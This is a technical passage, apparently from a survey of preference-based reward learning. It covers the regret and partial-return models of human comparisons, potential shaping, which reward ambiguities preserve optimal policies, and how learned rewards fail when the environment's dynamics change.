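The 1,812 delivery comparisons from the previous section also show how people judge segments. Knox and colleagues taught participants the task with the rewards expressed in dollars, then had each person compare 40 to 50 pairs of short routes on a 10 × 10 map. They removed the data of people who had misunderstood the task, which left 50 participants. They had designed the task so that bad moves were easy to spot but the best moves were hard to work out, which made it a fairly demanding test of the regret model.

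Since the researchers knew the true reward function, they could calculate how probable each model made people's answers. On answers held out from fitting, the average loss was 0.57 for regret and 0.62 for partial return, compared with 0.69 for a coin toss. The regret model typically gave people's actual answers a probability of about 57%, and the partial return model about 54%. Regret predicted the answers better, but neither model did so well, partly because people could also answer "same", and each of those answers has a loss of at least 0.69 under either model.

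Among pairs of segments whose partial returns differed by 1, people tended to prefer the segment that improved the vehicle's position more from start to end. The same was true among pairs whose partial returns differed by 2. The correlation was at least 0.3 in both groups, so people were considering more than the rewards within the segment.

The regret model also led to better policies, mainly when there were few comparisons. The researchers divided the data into training sets of equal size and fitted a reward function to each. With about 180 comparisons or more, both models always led to nearly optimal behaviour, and the regret model gave the higher average return in all but three of the sets. With 18 to 91 comparisons, the regret model led to nearly optimal behaviour more often. The partial return model would have done worse without the pairs with early endings.

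Simulations on 100 random delivery tasks gave a similar result. Each model learned from answers that followed that model exactly, and the regret model did better at every data set size.

The human evidence comes from one small map, and the participants had just learned the rewards from instructions. People may judge differently when they rely on their own sense of what is good, or when they can't tell what a competent agent would do.

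### When an algorithm mistakes regret for reward

Most systems that learn from comparisons assume that people judge by partial return. If people judge by regret instead, these systems misinterpret every answer. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) examines the consequences.

Both models add up a number for each step in a segment, then apply the logistic function to the difference between two segments' sums. The number is the reward in the partial return model and the optimal advantage in the regret model. The algorithm fits these numbers to people's answers, so if people judge by regret, it learns the optimal advantage, which the engineer then uses as a reward function.

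In the two-route task, the learned "reward" would be −0.9 for going left and 0 for every other step, so an agent trained on it correctly goes right. Knox and colleagues show that, in every environment, the optimal policies are the same as under the true reward if the algorithm learns the optimal advantage exactly. No action has a positive advantage, so no run can earn more than 0. Every state has at least one action with an advantage of 0, so the agent can always earn exactly 0 from then on by choosing only optimal actions. Any other action has a negative advantage, and later steps can't make up the loss.

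This is in fact another case of potential shaping. When an action has only one possible outcome, its optimal advantage is

A\*(s,a) = R(s,a,s′) + γV\*(s′) − V\*(s)

which is the true reward shaped with V\* as the potential. When outcomes are random, the right-hand side is an average over the possible next states.

Using the advantage as a reward lets the agent train with any discount rate, because the best future return is 0 from every state and discounting it changes nothing. In the two-route task, the agent still goes right at γ = 0.5, whereas the shaped rewards in the previous section made it go left. The agent can also learn faster, since the immediate reward already shows which action is best. Knox and colleagues confirmed this on 100 simulated grids, with advantages learned from 100,000 comparisons each. But the guarantee applies only while the environment stays the same, because each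 advantage already includes the value of what comes next.

### How small errors can stop an agent from finishing

An algorithm never learns the optimal advantage exactly. Comparing segments of equal length also leaves a constant shift undetermined, so the learned score of the best action in a state may be above or below 0.

In the grid world where each step costs 1, stepping away from the goal and back again has a total advantage of −2. If every learned score is 1.5 too high, the total becomes +1, and an agent that treats the scores as rewards will move back and forth forever. Scores that are too low can have the opposite effect.

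Knox and colleagues propose predicting these failures by finding the loop with the highest total score, where a loop is a segment that starts and ends in the same state. In an undiscounted task without random outcomes, an agent trained on the scores will never finish if this total is positive, and will always finish if it is negative.

An engineer can avoid the problem by skipping reinforcement learning and having the agent take the highest-scoring action in each state, because a constant error doesn't change which action scores highest. Knox and colleagues compared the two approaches in 1,080 simulated runs on grids of at most ten cells. The approaches performed equally well in all but 75 runs, and in 73 of those the loop total correctly predicted which one would do better. But the researchers don't know what determines the loop total in practice, so an engineer can't assume it will have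 the right sign.

Including the steps after a run ends, as in the earlier fix for constant shifts, moved the highest score in each state closer to 0, but not exactly to 0. Subtracting that highest score from all the scores in the state removed the difference between the two approaches on 90 small grids.

Both of these shortcuts can fail if people judge by partial return. In the two-route task, both first steps earn 0, so picking the highest reward at the start gives no reason to go right. Subtracting the highest reward in each state would turn every reward into 0, so Knox and colleagues don't recommend the subtraction in practice. Treating the scores as rewards often works under either model of judgment, which may be why the standard method has succeeded despite describing people's judgments poorly. But Knox and colleagues warn that doing so often gives the agent an arbitrary tendency to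 seek or avoid the end of a run.

### Can people learn to judge one way?

Instead of looking for the model that best describes people, an engineer could try to get people to follow the model that the algorithm assumes. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested three ways of doing this with the delivery task:

- **Information on screen:** the interface displayed each segment's partial return or regret.
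- **Training:** people learned to calculate one of the two quantities and practised using it. They then judged segments without seeing the numbers.
- **Wording:** the question became "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" for partial return. The regret and control groups answered the same questions as in the tunnel experiment described earlier, about better decision-making and about which path they preferred.

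In a follow-up, people trained on the delivery task and then judged a visually different task with other rewards. The table compares each group with a control group. The researchers assessed the last column from plots, without a statistical test.

| Method | Intended model | People (method / control) | Did answers fit the model better? | Did the learned reward lead to better behaviour? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
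| Information on screen | partial return | 39 / 42 | yes (p < 0.01) | yes |
| Information on screen | regret | 43 / 42 | yes (p < 0.01) | yes |
| Training, same task | partial return | 10 / 10 | yes (p < 0.01) | no |
| Training, same task | regret | 10 / 10 | yes (p < 0.01) | yes |
| Training, new task | partial return | 10 / 10 | yes (p < 0.01) | yes |
| Training, new task | regret | 10 / 10 | no | yes |
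| Wording | partial return | 9 / 9 | yes (p < 0.05) | yes |
| Wording | regret | 9 / 9 | slightly, not significant | yes |

Showing people the numbers worked for both models but is impractical, because anyone who could calculate them would already know the reward function. Training people is more realistic, and it had a clear effect on the original task. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute the poor behaviour learned after partial-return training, mentioned in the previous section, to partial return's identifiability problems. Getting people to follow a model is therefore of little use if answers that fit the model don't contain enough information about the reward function.

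Training people to judge by regret did not carry over to the new task. The researchers suspect that calculating regret was too tiring, and participants trained on regret reported more trouble concentrating than those trained on partial return. The researchers suggest teaching people to judge regret by intuition instead. There was also less room for improvement, because the untrained control group's answers already fitted regret better than the trained group's answers fitted partial return. This agrees with the earlier finding that people lean towards regret by default.

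The researchers say they aim to change how people express their preferences, not what they want. The experiments can't fully test this, because all participants learned the true reward function before they started. If labellers had only their own wishes to go by, a question about "better decision-making" might also change which outcomes they considered important.

### Judging by what the agent will do next

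The regret model assumes that the labeller knows what an optimal agent would do. Assmus and colleagues argue that labellers may not know this, but can often guess how well the agent they are watching will do next. Their model, described in the previous section, adds this guess to the rewards in the segment. If an agent is moving towards a goal, the labeller can give it credit for that without knowing the best route.

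This can give different answers from both partial return and regret. Suppose each step in a grid world gives a reward of -1, and the agent will go straight to the goal after the clip ends. In one clip, the agent starts 10 steps from the goal and moves 2 steps closer. In the other, it starts 3 steps from the goal and moves 2 steps farther away.

| | Moves closer, from 10 steps away | Moves off, from 3 steps away | Preferred clip |
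|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −2 | −2 | neither |
| Regret | 0 | 4 | moves closer |
| Partial return plus future | −10 | −7 | moves off |

In the last row, the model of Assmus and colleagues ranks the clip with the worse decisions higher because that clip starts much closer to the goal, and the model doesn't adjust for the starting point. If both clips started in the same state, the model would rank them as regret does. In general, though, its rankings depend on the agent's current policy, so they go out of date as the agent improves. Their algorithm therefore collects new comparisons in each round.

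Cho and colleagues combine the two ideas. Like regret, their score measures a shortfall from the best possible return, but it assumes that after each action the agent continues with the policy that produced the clip. For a single step, the shortfall is V\*(s) − Q(s,a), where Q is the expected return if the agent takes action a and then follows that policy. Suppose a robot takes the right step but will then waste six moves, each with a reward of −1. The step has a regret of 0 in Knox and colleagues' model, but a shortfall of 6 in this one.

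This matters when a data set mixes clips from good and bad policies. If one clip ends well and another ends badly after the same action, an algorithm that treats both policies as optimal has to attribute the difference to chance. Cho and colleagues therefore label each clip with the policy that produced it, which is usually easy to record when researchers generate the clips themselves.

The tests covered six simulated robot-arm tasks and used data that mixed policies with 20% and 50% success rates. When each segment appeared in only one comparison, the new method succeeded in 66% of attempts on average. A similar method based on the optimal advantage, which ignores which policy produced each segment, succeeded in 40%. The gap was almost as large without the mixture (72% to 51%), so the mixture can't explain most of it. A third method, which first fits a reward function, averaged 58% on the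 mixed data and did better than the new method on three of the six tasks.

A simulated labeller based on a fully trained agent gave all the answers, so these results don't show whether people take the source of a clip into account. People would often have to guess the source from a few seconds of behaviour.

### Comparing complete runs to avoid the choice

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* has people compare complete trajectories, which reduces the harm from assuming the wrong model of preference. If outcomes aren't random and both trajectories start in the same state, partial return and regret predict the same answers. The model of Assmus and colleagues also predicts these answers, because people have nothing left to guess after a trajectory ends.

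Complete runs take longer to watch, and when outcomes are random they don't settle whether a labeller is judging the result or the decision.

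## When do all the rewards that fit lead to the same optimal policy?

An engineer who only wants a good policy can ignore the ambiguity if every reward function that fits the answers has the same optimal policies. The earlier sections described which changes to the reward each kind of comparison fails to detect, and we now need to determine which of these changes also leave the optimal policies unchanged.

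### Changes that are harmless under any dynamics

Potential shaping lowers the return of every run from a given start state by the same amount. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) points out that the start state doesn't depend on the policy, so the best policies stay the best whatever the dynamics are. The online lecture notes *Reward Shaping* add that shaping preserves near-optimality. For example, a policy that falls 0.1 short of the best possible return before shaping is still 0.1 short afterwards.

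Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that shaping is also the only addition with this property. *Robusta* (2021), a paper on automated feature selection, restates their theorem along these lines:

**Theorem (Ng, Harada and Russell).** Let F(s,a,s′) be an amount added to the reward for each step.

- If F is potential shaping, every optimal policy under R + F is also optimal under R, for all dynamics and all reward functions R.
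- If F is not potential shaping, there are dynamics and a reward function R for which no optimal policy under R + F is optimal under R.

The two-route task illustrates the second part. Suppose F adds 0.5 to the first step on the left and nothing elsewhere. This isn't shaping, because it raises the left route's return from 0.9 to 1.4 and leaves the right route's return at 1.8. The right route is still better, so the agent still goes right. But if the step from A were worth 1.5 instead of 1, the left route would return 1.35 without the bonus and 1.85 with it, and the agent would wrongly go left.

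Positive scaling also preserves the optimal policies under any dynamics. This is consistent with the theorem, which is about a fixed F that must preserve the optimal policies of every reward function it is added to. Doubling R means adding R to itself, and adding R to some other reward function could change that function's optimal policy.

The 1999 proof of the second part assumes that the engineer knows nothing about the dynamics, so any step might be possible, even a jump from one corner of a grid to the other. Engineers usually know more. Jenner and colleagues prove that shaping is still the only safe addition for someone who knows that certain steps are impossible, provided that wherever a state has two possible next states, different actions could lead to them. The result covers, for example, an engineer who knows that the environment is a grid world but not where the walls are or how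 often the robot's wheels slip.

### More changes are harmless when the dynamics are fixed

Many more changes are harmless if the agent will only ever act in one known environment. Skalse and colleagues call a change from R₁ to R₂ optimality-preserving if there is a function Ψ that assigns a number to each state such that, for every state s and action a,

E[R₂(s,a,s′) + γΨ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s)

with equality exactly when a is an optimal action in s under R₁. Here E is the average over the next states s′ that the action can lead to.

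**Theorem 3.2.** In a given environment, two reward functions have the same optimal policies exactly when they differ by an optimality-preserving change.

Under the original reward, an optimal action's expected reward plus the discounted value of the next state equals the best expected return V\*(s), and every other action gives less. The definition imposes the same condition with R₂ in place of the original reward and Ψ in place of V\*. Any Ψ that meets this condition is therefore the best expected return under R₂, and the actions that attain it are the ones that were optimal before.

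This gives a way to build other reward functions with the same optimal policy. We pick any value for each state, except terminal states, whose value stays 0. We then give each optimal action the reward it needs to reach its state's chosen value, and give every other action less than it would need to reach that value.

In the two-route task, suppose we pick Ψ = 20 at the start, −3 at A and 10 at B. The agent has only one action at A and one at B, so those actions must earn −3 and 10. Going right at the start must earn 20 − 0.9 × 10 = 11. Going left can earn anything below 20 − 0.9 × (−3) = 22.7. With a reward of 22 for going left, the right route is better by 0.7, and with a reward of −100 it is better by 122.7, so the optimal policy is the same in both cases.

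In the task with three exits, worth 0, 1 and 3, shaping and scaling preserve the ratio of the gaps between these values. An optimality-preserving change can also swap the values of the two worse exits or make one of them worth −1,000, as long as the third exit remains the best.

Two special cases are shaping, where Ψ = V\* − Φ, and scaling by a positive factor c, where Ψ = cV\*. The other changes in this class preserve the optimal policy only under the dynamics used to calculate the average. The next section covers what can happen when the dynamics change.

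### A verdict for each kind of comparison

The table below applies these results to an unchanged environment. It assumes unlimited answers from people who judge by partial return, and a known discount rate below 1. If the noise level β is unknown, Bradley-Terry comparisons also don't determine the reward's scale, but this doesn't affect any of the table's conclusions.

| Comparisons | What they leave open | Do all rewards that fit have the same optimal policies? |
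|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, full trajectories | shaping, rewards of unreachable steps | yes, in every state the agent can reach |
| Noiseless, full trajectories | shaping, scaling, rewards of unreachable steps and often the sizes of gaps | yes if each action has one possible outcome, not always if outcomes are random |
| Bradley-Terry, segments of all lengths | rewards of impossible steps | yes |
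| Bradley-Terry, equal-length segments without early endings | usually a constant shift | yes if runs never end, not always if they can |
| Bradley-Terry, equal-length segments with early endings | at most shaping with one value of Φ before the end | yes, if the labeller treats the time after the end as worth 0 |

With Bradley-Terry comparisons of full trajectories, all the rewards that fit lead to the same optimal policy, even if labellers only compare trajectories that share a start state. Φ can then differ between start states, but this doesn't change the optimal policy because the agent doesn't choose where it starts.

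Rewards that fit the same noiseless comparisons can lead to different optimal policies, as in the earlier gamble, where a win could be worth 11 or 9. Comparing segments wouldn't help, because every trajectory in that example has only one step.

The last row follows from a calculation. Suppose again that two reward functions predict the same answers about all n-step segments, so their difference Δ has the same discounted sum k on each one. If a segment starts at the final step, nothing follows that step, so its Δ equals k. If a segment starts one step earlier, that step's Δ plus γk must also equal k, so its Δ is (1 − γ)k. Continuing backwards gives (1 − γ)k for every earlier step on the way to the end. Shaping adds these same amounts when Φ is −k in every state before the end and 0 afterwards. If some segments don't reach the end, k must be 0, and the comparisons then determine the reward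 function completely.

### Why the same optimal policy may be too weak a test

These results matter most if training finds an optimal policy. Skalse and colleagues note that reinforcement learning algorithms are often not guaranteed to find one, and suggest that it may be prudent to preserve the order of all policies.

Suppose that three exits have these rewards:

| | Exit 1 | Exit 2 | Exit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
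| True reward | −100 | 2.9 | 3 |
| Learned reward | 2.9 | −100 | 3 |

Exit 3 is best under both reward functions, so they pass the test. Suppose, though, that training stops at a policy that takes exit 3 in 90% of runs and exit 1 in the other 10%. This policy is nearly optimal under the learned reward, with an expected return of 2.99, but its expected return under the true reward is −7.3. Shaping cannot cause this, because it keeps near-optimal policies near-optimal.

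This kind of failure is possible when the rankings differ. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) cites a 2022 result that if two reward functions don't rank all policies in the same way, they must rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, unless one of them gives every policy the same expected return. Moving from one of these policies to the other raises the learned return and lowers the true return. Training may never make that move, but agreement on the optimal policies doesn't rule it out.

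Skalse and Abate work out which changes preserve the whole ranking.

**Theorem 26.** In a given environment, two reward functions rank all policies the same way by expected return exactly when they differ by potential shaping, positive scaling and S′-redistribution.

S′-redistribution changes the rewards for an action's possible outcomes while keeping their average the same. In the gamble with equal chances of winning 11 and losing 10, changing the win to 1 and the loss to 0 keeps the average at 0.5, so every policy's expected return stays the same.

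These three changes preserve the ranking because redistribution doesn't change any policy's expected return, shaping lowers them all by the same amount, and scaling multiplies them all by the same positive number. We can sketch why no other change does. A policy's expected return is a weighted sum of the expected rewards for each action in each state. The weights are how often the policy takes that action in that state, with later steps counting for less. Two such sums that rank every policy alike, including randomised ones, can differ only by a positive factor and an added constant, as Celsius and Fahrenheit do. The factor is a scaling of the reward. After removing it, the two returns differ by the same amount for every policy, and only shaping and redistribution can produce such a difference.

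All the Bradley-Terry comparisons that passed in the table also pass this stricter test, because they leave only shaping, scaling and irrelevant steps undetermined. They contain more information than the test requires. A labeller who sees individual outcomes would answer differently if a win were worth 1 instead of 11, even though this redistribution doesn't change any policy's expected return.

Noiseless comparisons of full trajectories no longer suffice, even when each action has only one possible outcome, because they don't determine how randomised policies rank. With exits worth 0, 1 and 3, a policy that picks the first or third exit by a coin flip earns 1.5 on average, more than a policy that always takes the second. If the second exit were worth 2, the coin flip would be the worse policy, but a noiseless labeller would give the same answers. Many training algorithms gradually improve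 randomised policies, which requires comparing such policies along the way.

Two reward functions with identical rankings can differ in how easy they are to learn from. According to *Reward Shaping*, Wiewiora showed in 2003 that shaping has the same benefits as adding Φ to the learner's initial value estimates. With the earlier potential of 10 at A and −5 at B, the agent would in effect start with its value estimate raised by 10 at A and lowered by 5 at B, and would have to unlearn this. Designers choose Φ to speed up learning, but a Φ that arises by accident from fitting a reward to comparisons is as likely to slow learning down.

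The accident can also change during training. In the method of Christiano and colleagues, for example, the algorithm keeps adjusting the reward function to fit new answers. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) emphasises that the classical guarantee is for a potential that stays the same over time. Suppose the algorithm updates the reward just after the agent enters A, and Φ(A) drops from 10 to 0. The agent has already collected the extra 9 for entering A, and no later reward cancels it. The error is temporary because later runs use only the new reward function, but a learner that stores old rewards or value estimates may take some time to correct it.

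### Scaling under an entropy or KL penalty

Positive scaling preserves the ranking of policies by expected return, but many training algorithms maximise something else as well. Some add a bonus for entropy, which measures how evenly a policy spreads its choices over the available actions. Others subtract a penalty for Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's choices have moved from those of a reference policy. With a penalty weight of α, the algorithm maximises

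expected return − α × penalty

where the penalty is the KL divergence or minus the entropy. If we double every reward, this becomes

2 × expected return − α × penalty = 2 × [expected return − (α/2) × penalty]

The 2 in front doesn't affect which policy is best, so doubling the reward has the same effect as halving the penalty weight.

Shaping still doesn't change the optimal policy, because it doesn't affect the penalty. This agrees with Theorem 3.3 of Skalse and colleagues, which shows that the optimal policy under an entropy bonus determines the reward up to shaping and S′-redistribution. Scaling the reward, however, can change that policy.

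If the agent makes a single choice, the best policy under a KL penalty picks each action with a probability proportional to

(reference probability) × exp(reward / α)

The table shows how often the agent picks the better of two actions when α is 1.

| Reference policy picks the better action | Reward gap of 1 | Reward gap of 2 | Reward gap of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 73% | 88% | 95% |
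| 10% of the time | 23% | 45% | 69% |

When the reference policy picks both actions equally often, the KL penalty is equivalent to an entropy bonus. In the second row, scaling the reward changes which action the agent usually takes.

The labeller's noise level therefore matters again. Suppose two people both think that one action is better by 1, but one answers with β = 1 and the other, more careful, answers with β = 3. An algorithm that assumes β = 1 for both will learn gaps of 1 and 3. With the reference policy in the second row, the agent picks the better action 23% of the time after learning from the first person and 69% after learning from the second, although their preferences are equally strong.

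With noiseless answers, the scale of the fitted reward depends on when fitting stops. If a reward function ranks every pair correctly, multiplying it by any number greater than 1 makes the recorded answers more probable under the Bradley-Terry model. The scale therefore keeps growing as fitting continues, which weakens the penalty relative to the reward in the next stage of training.

Dividing all the rewards by their standard deviation doesn't reliably solve this, because shaping changes the standard deviation. In the two-route task, it is 0.83 for the four true rewards and 7.6 for the shaped ones. After the division, the right route's advantage is 1.09 with the true rewards and 0.12 with the shaped ones. With an entropy bonus of weight 1, the agent goes right 75% of the time in the first case and 53% in the second. It would be safer to divide by the standard deviation of the returns from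 a fixed set of runs with the same start state, because shaping doesn't change the differences between those returns.

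## When does a learned reward produce unintended behaviour under new dynamics?

People often learn a reward function in one environment and use it in another. For example, engineers might collect comparisons in a simulator and then train a real robot whose wheels slip more often. Reward functions that share an optimal policy in the simulator may have different optimal policies in the real world. Ambiguity between them that was harmless in the simulator can therefore cause unintended behaviour in the real robot.

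### Familiar steps at new odds

Potential shaping remains harmless when the new dynamics change only the odds of steps that were already possible in training. Suppose that in training, the robot in the two-route task reaches the place it steers towards 90% of the time and slips to the other place 10% of the time. Someone then wires the steering backwards, which reverses these odds. Under the true reward, steering left now has an expected return of 1.71 and steering right 0.99. The shaped reward from earlier pays 9 for reaching A, −9 for leaving it, −4.5 for reaching B and 7 for leaving it. Each run still has the same return under both reward functions, so the expected returns are also the same. An agent that retrains on the shaped reward correctly learns to steer left.

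Bradley-Terry comparisons of full trajectories determine the reward function except for shaping and the rewards of unreachable steps, so they provide enough information for this kind of change in dynamics. Skalse and Abate prove a more general result.

**Proposition 86.** Two reward functions give the same preferences between all probability distributions over trajectories from a shared start state exactly when they differ by potential shaping and positive scaling.

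New dynamics only change which distributions over trajectories the agent can produce, so shaping and scaling are safe under any dynamics. A few other changes are safe too. Suppose only one action gives any reward, and the reward is 1 if the action leads to one state and 0.5 if it leads to another. Swapping the two rewards is neither shaping nor scaling, but it doesn't change how policies rank under any dynamics, because a policy still does better the more often and the earlier it takes that action.

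Theorem 54 of Skalse and Abate shows that data that leave shaping undetermined can't guarantee the right policy after any change to the discount rate, however small, unless the agent's actions have no effect on which state comes next.

### Steps that were impossible in training

Suppose a builder opens a door from the start to room C, which no run could reach before. Going through C is worth nothing, but the neural network happens to output 0 for the step in and 5 for the step out. The learned return is 4.5 for this route and 1.8 for the right route, so the agent goes through C. Comparing segments that begin in C would have determined the reward for the step out, but not for the step in, which did not exist yet.

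An agent that maximises the learned return seeks out the steps with the largest overestimates, so errors of this kind don't average out. Suppose the new environment opens ten worthless routes, and each independently has a 10% chance of a learned return above 1.8. There is a 65% chance that at least one of them attracts the agent, and with 50 such routes the chance is over 99%. Underestimates cause a less noticeable problem, because the agent ignores a new shortcut that people would have liked it to take.

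Skalse and colleagues note that no guarantee is possible if the two environments have very different reachable states. The learned reward then depends mostly on the algorithm's inductive bias, its tendency to pick some reward functions over others when many fit the data.

### Rewards that leave out the next state

Many reward models, including the one Christiano and colleagues used in 2017, receive only the state and the action. If every action has one possible outcome in training, leaving out the next state seems to lose no information, because the state and action determine it. The shaped reward in the original two-route task then becomes 9 for steering left at the start and −4.5 for steering right.

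Suppose that steering left now ends the run at once. That choice is worth 0, but the learned reward for it is still 9, compared with a return of 1.8 for the right route, so the agent steers left. In training, the 9 did no harm because a reward of −9 always followed it. The learned reward for steering left therefore depended on where that action led under the old dynamics.

Training would have exposed this error if the robot had sometimes slipped. When the robot steers left but slips to B, the true return is 1.8, the same as for an ordinary run through B. The learned reward gives it 9 + 0.9 × 7 = 15.3. If a labeller compared these two runs and picked each half the time, those choices would rule out the learned reward.

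Giving the model the next state as input helps only partly. The step from the start straight to the end is new, so the comparisons don't constrain its learned reward. The network would output the correct value of 0 only if it happened to extend the shaping formula to this step.

Using the optimal advantage as a reward causes similar failures, because the guarantee from Knox and colleagues covers only the environment in which people judged the decisions. In the two-route task, the learned reward is −0.9 for going left and 0 for everything else. If the dynamics change so that going right ends the run with nothing, the agent still goes right and misses the 0.9 available on the left.

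A new obstacle can trap the agent. In the grid world where each step has a reward of −1, the learned reward is the advantage, which is 0 for a step towards the goal and −2 for a step away from it. Suppose the goal is three squares ahead and someone puts an obstacle directly in front of the agent. The detour begins with a sidestep, which moves the agent away from the goal and so gets −2 under the learned reward. Pushing against the obstacle still counts as a step towards the goal and gets 0, so the agent pushes forever. Under the true reward, each push gets −1, while the detour reaches the goal with a total of −5.

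Fu, Luo and Levine try to avoid such problems by making the reward depend only on the state, and they test this approach in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017). In the two-route task, both first steps then earn the same reward, so the potential must be equal at A and B. If it is 10 at both, the learned rewards are 9 for leaving the start, −9 for leaving A and −8 for leaving B. If someone swaps the controls, so that left leads to B and right leads to A, these rewards still give the correct returns, 1.8 for left and 0.9 for right.

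But if steering left ends the run at once, the state-only reward gives that choice 9, just as the state-action reward did. Restricting the reward to states handles changes in where actions lead, but not changes in when a run ends. A state-only reward also can't penalise an action regardless of where it leads, such as a movement that wastes energy.

### Runs that end in new places

Even a reward model that takes the next state as input can fail if runs end somewhere new. Suppose the robot still reaches A when it goes left, but a pit at A now ends the run. The learned reward for this familiar step is still 9, but the run ends before the −9 that used to follow. The robot therefore goes left, falls into the pit and earns no true reward. Shaping is harmless only if the potential is zero wherever runs end, and here the potential at A is 10.

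A constant shift in the learned reward is harmless in an endless task with discounting, but it can cause the same kind of failure once runs can end. Suppose a patrolling robot's true reward is 1 per step and its learned reward is −1 per step. At γ = 0.9, patrolling forever is worth 10 under the true reward and −10 under the learned one. If an engineer adds a dock where the robot can end its run for a reward of 0, a robot that maximises the learned reward will go straight to the dock.

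Bradley-Terry comparisons of segments of all lengths would prevent both errors, because they determine the reward for each familiar step.

### Order without size

A deterministic simulator can also hide errors in the sizes of rewards. Suppose that three routes have true returns of 0, 1 and 10, and that an algorithm fitted to noiseless comparisons has learned 0, 1 and 1.5. In the simulator, the agent takes the third route under either reward function. On the real robot, the third route fails half the time and then gives 0. Its expected return is therefore 5 under the true reward function but 0.75 under the learned one, so an agent that maximises the learned reward takes the second route instead.

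| | Third route, fails half the time | Second route | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 5 | 1 | third |
| Learned reward | 0.75 | 1 | second |

The agent plays safe and loses 4 per run on average. Under the true reward, the third route is worth trying if it succeeds more than 10% of the time, but under the learned reward it is worth trying only if it succeeds more than 67% of the time. The agent therefore makes the wrong choice whenever the success rate is between 10% and 67%.

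The algorithm can also overestimate a return. If the third route's true return were 1.5 but the algorithm had learned 100, the agent would try that route even at a success rate of 5%, where the true expected return is 0.075.

The agent behaves perfectly in the simulator, so more tests there would not reveal the problem. A Bradley-Terry labeller's mistakes could reveal it, because their frequency depends on the difference in return between the two trajectories being compared.

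### Rewards that agree only at the old odds

For some other kinds of data, even a small change in the odds removes every guarantee, because S′-redistribution preserves an action's average reward only at the original odds. Suppose an action has two equally likely outcomes. One reward function assigns 1 to each outcome, and another assigns 11 to the first and −9 to the second, so both functions average 1. If the odds change to 10% and 90%, the first function still averages 1, but the second averages 0.1 × 11 + 0.9 × (−9) = −7.

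Skalse and colleagues prove that the new averages can be anything at all.

**Theorem 4.2.** Let R₁ be any reward function and L any function that assigns a number to each action in each state. For any two sets of dynamics, some S′-redistribution of R₁ under the first has expected reward L(s,a) under the second for every state s and action a where the two differ.

The proof amounts to solving two equations for each such action. In the example, we need rewards x and y for the two outcomes that satisfy

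0.5x + 0.5y = 1

0.1x + 0.9y = L

Because the two sets of odds differ, these equations always have a solution. For L = −7 the solution is (11, −9), and for L = 100 it is (−122.75, 124.75). An algorithm given only the average at the old odds could therefore learn a reward function that makes the action look terrible or wonderful at the new odds. Skalse and Abate add that changing the dynamics at a single state is enough to lose the guarantee that the optimal policy is right.

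The theorem sets no limit on the size of the rewards. If the odds change only from 50% to 51% for the first outcome, an average of −7 requires rewards of −399 and 401. If every reward must lie between −10 and 10, moving one percentage point of probability changes an action's average reward by at most 0.2. That is a small error for a single choice, but an error of 0.2 on every step adds up to 20 over an endless run with γ = 0.99. The theorem shows that such reward functions fit the data, but not that a learning algorithm is likely to pick one.

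When the dynamics change more, unintended behaviour doesn't require extreme rewards. Skalse and Abate give the example of a grid where, during training, moving right takes the agent right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, with equal probability. The other three moves vary in the same way. In the new environment, every move goes straight. The following rewards have the property they describe.

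| Direction the agent actually moves | R₁ | R₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 1 | −1 |
| Diagonally right | 1 | 2 |
| Left | −1 | 1 |
| Diagonally left | −1 | −2 |
| Up or down | 0 | 0 |

Under both reward functions, choosing "right" in training earns 1 on average, "left" earns −1, and "up" and "down" earn 0. Without slipping, moving right is still best under R₁, but moving left is best under R₂. If R₁ is the true reward and the algorithm learned R₂, the agent moves left when it should move right.

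### Which data Theorem 4.2 covers

The theorem applies to any data source that S′-redistribution leaves unchanged. Such sources include anything computed from a Q-function, which gives the expected return of each action in each state. Demonstrations are the main example, because demonstrators are usually modelled as choosing actions by their expected returns.

Comparisons of trajectories by return are different because the labeller sees which outcome occurred. Even noiseless comparisons separate (1, 1) from (11, −9), since the labeller is indifferent between the outcomes under (1, 1) and prefers the first under (11, −9). The theorem therefore does not show that comparisons by return are too ambiguous.

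Comparisons cannot distinguish the rewards (1, 1) from (11, −9) if labellers judge decisions by regret and correct for luck, because regret depends on the same expected returns that guide a demonstrator. A reward model that takes only the state and action as input has a related problem even when labellers compare returns, because it must assign both outcomes the same reward.

The next table extends the previous section's conclusions to changed environments. It again assumes unlimited answers to comparisons and a reward model that takes the next state as an input. It leaves out steps that were impossible in training, since no comparison determines their rewards.

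| Comparisons | Are the optimal policies right if familiar steps have new odds? | And if runs end in new places? |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, full trajectories | yes | not always |
| Noiseless, full trajectories | not always | not always |
| Bradley-Terry, segments of all lengths | yes | yes |
| Bradley-Terry, equal-length segments without early endings | yes if runs never end | not always |
| Bradley-Terry, judged by regret | not always | not always |

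### Learning with a wrong model of the dynamics

The dynamics can also distort the reward during learning. An algorithm that fits partial returns to fully visible segments doesn't need to know the dynamics, but when the recordings show only part of the state, the algorithm has to estimate the rest. Zolnouri and Cayci (2026) study this case in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*. Their algorithm uses a learned model of the dynamics to estimate how probable each hidden state is, then fits a Bradley-Terry reward to those estimates.

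The error in the learned reward is at most the sum of three parts. The first comes from having a limited number of comparisons and shrinks as people provide more. The second comes from the regularisation that keeps the fit stable. The third comes from errors in the model of the dynamics, and more comparisons don't remove it.

Errors in the hidden-state estimates could build up over a trajectory, because each estimate relies on the one before. Zolnouri and Cayci prove that this build-up stays bounded if

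α = (1 − κ_P)(4 − 3κ_Φ) < 1

Here κ_P measures how much the possible next states overlap when the agent takes the same action in two different states, and κ_Φ measures how much the observations from two states overlap. Both range from 0 to 1. If κ_P is 0.8 and κ_Φ is 0.5, then α is 0.5, and the expected error never exceeds twice the bound for a single step. If different states always lead to different next states, κ_P is 0 and α is at least 1, so the result gives no guarantee. The estimates may still be good when α is 1 or more.

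### Training new agents on a learned reward

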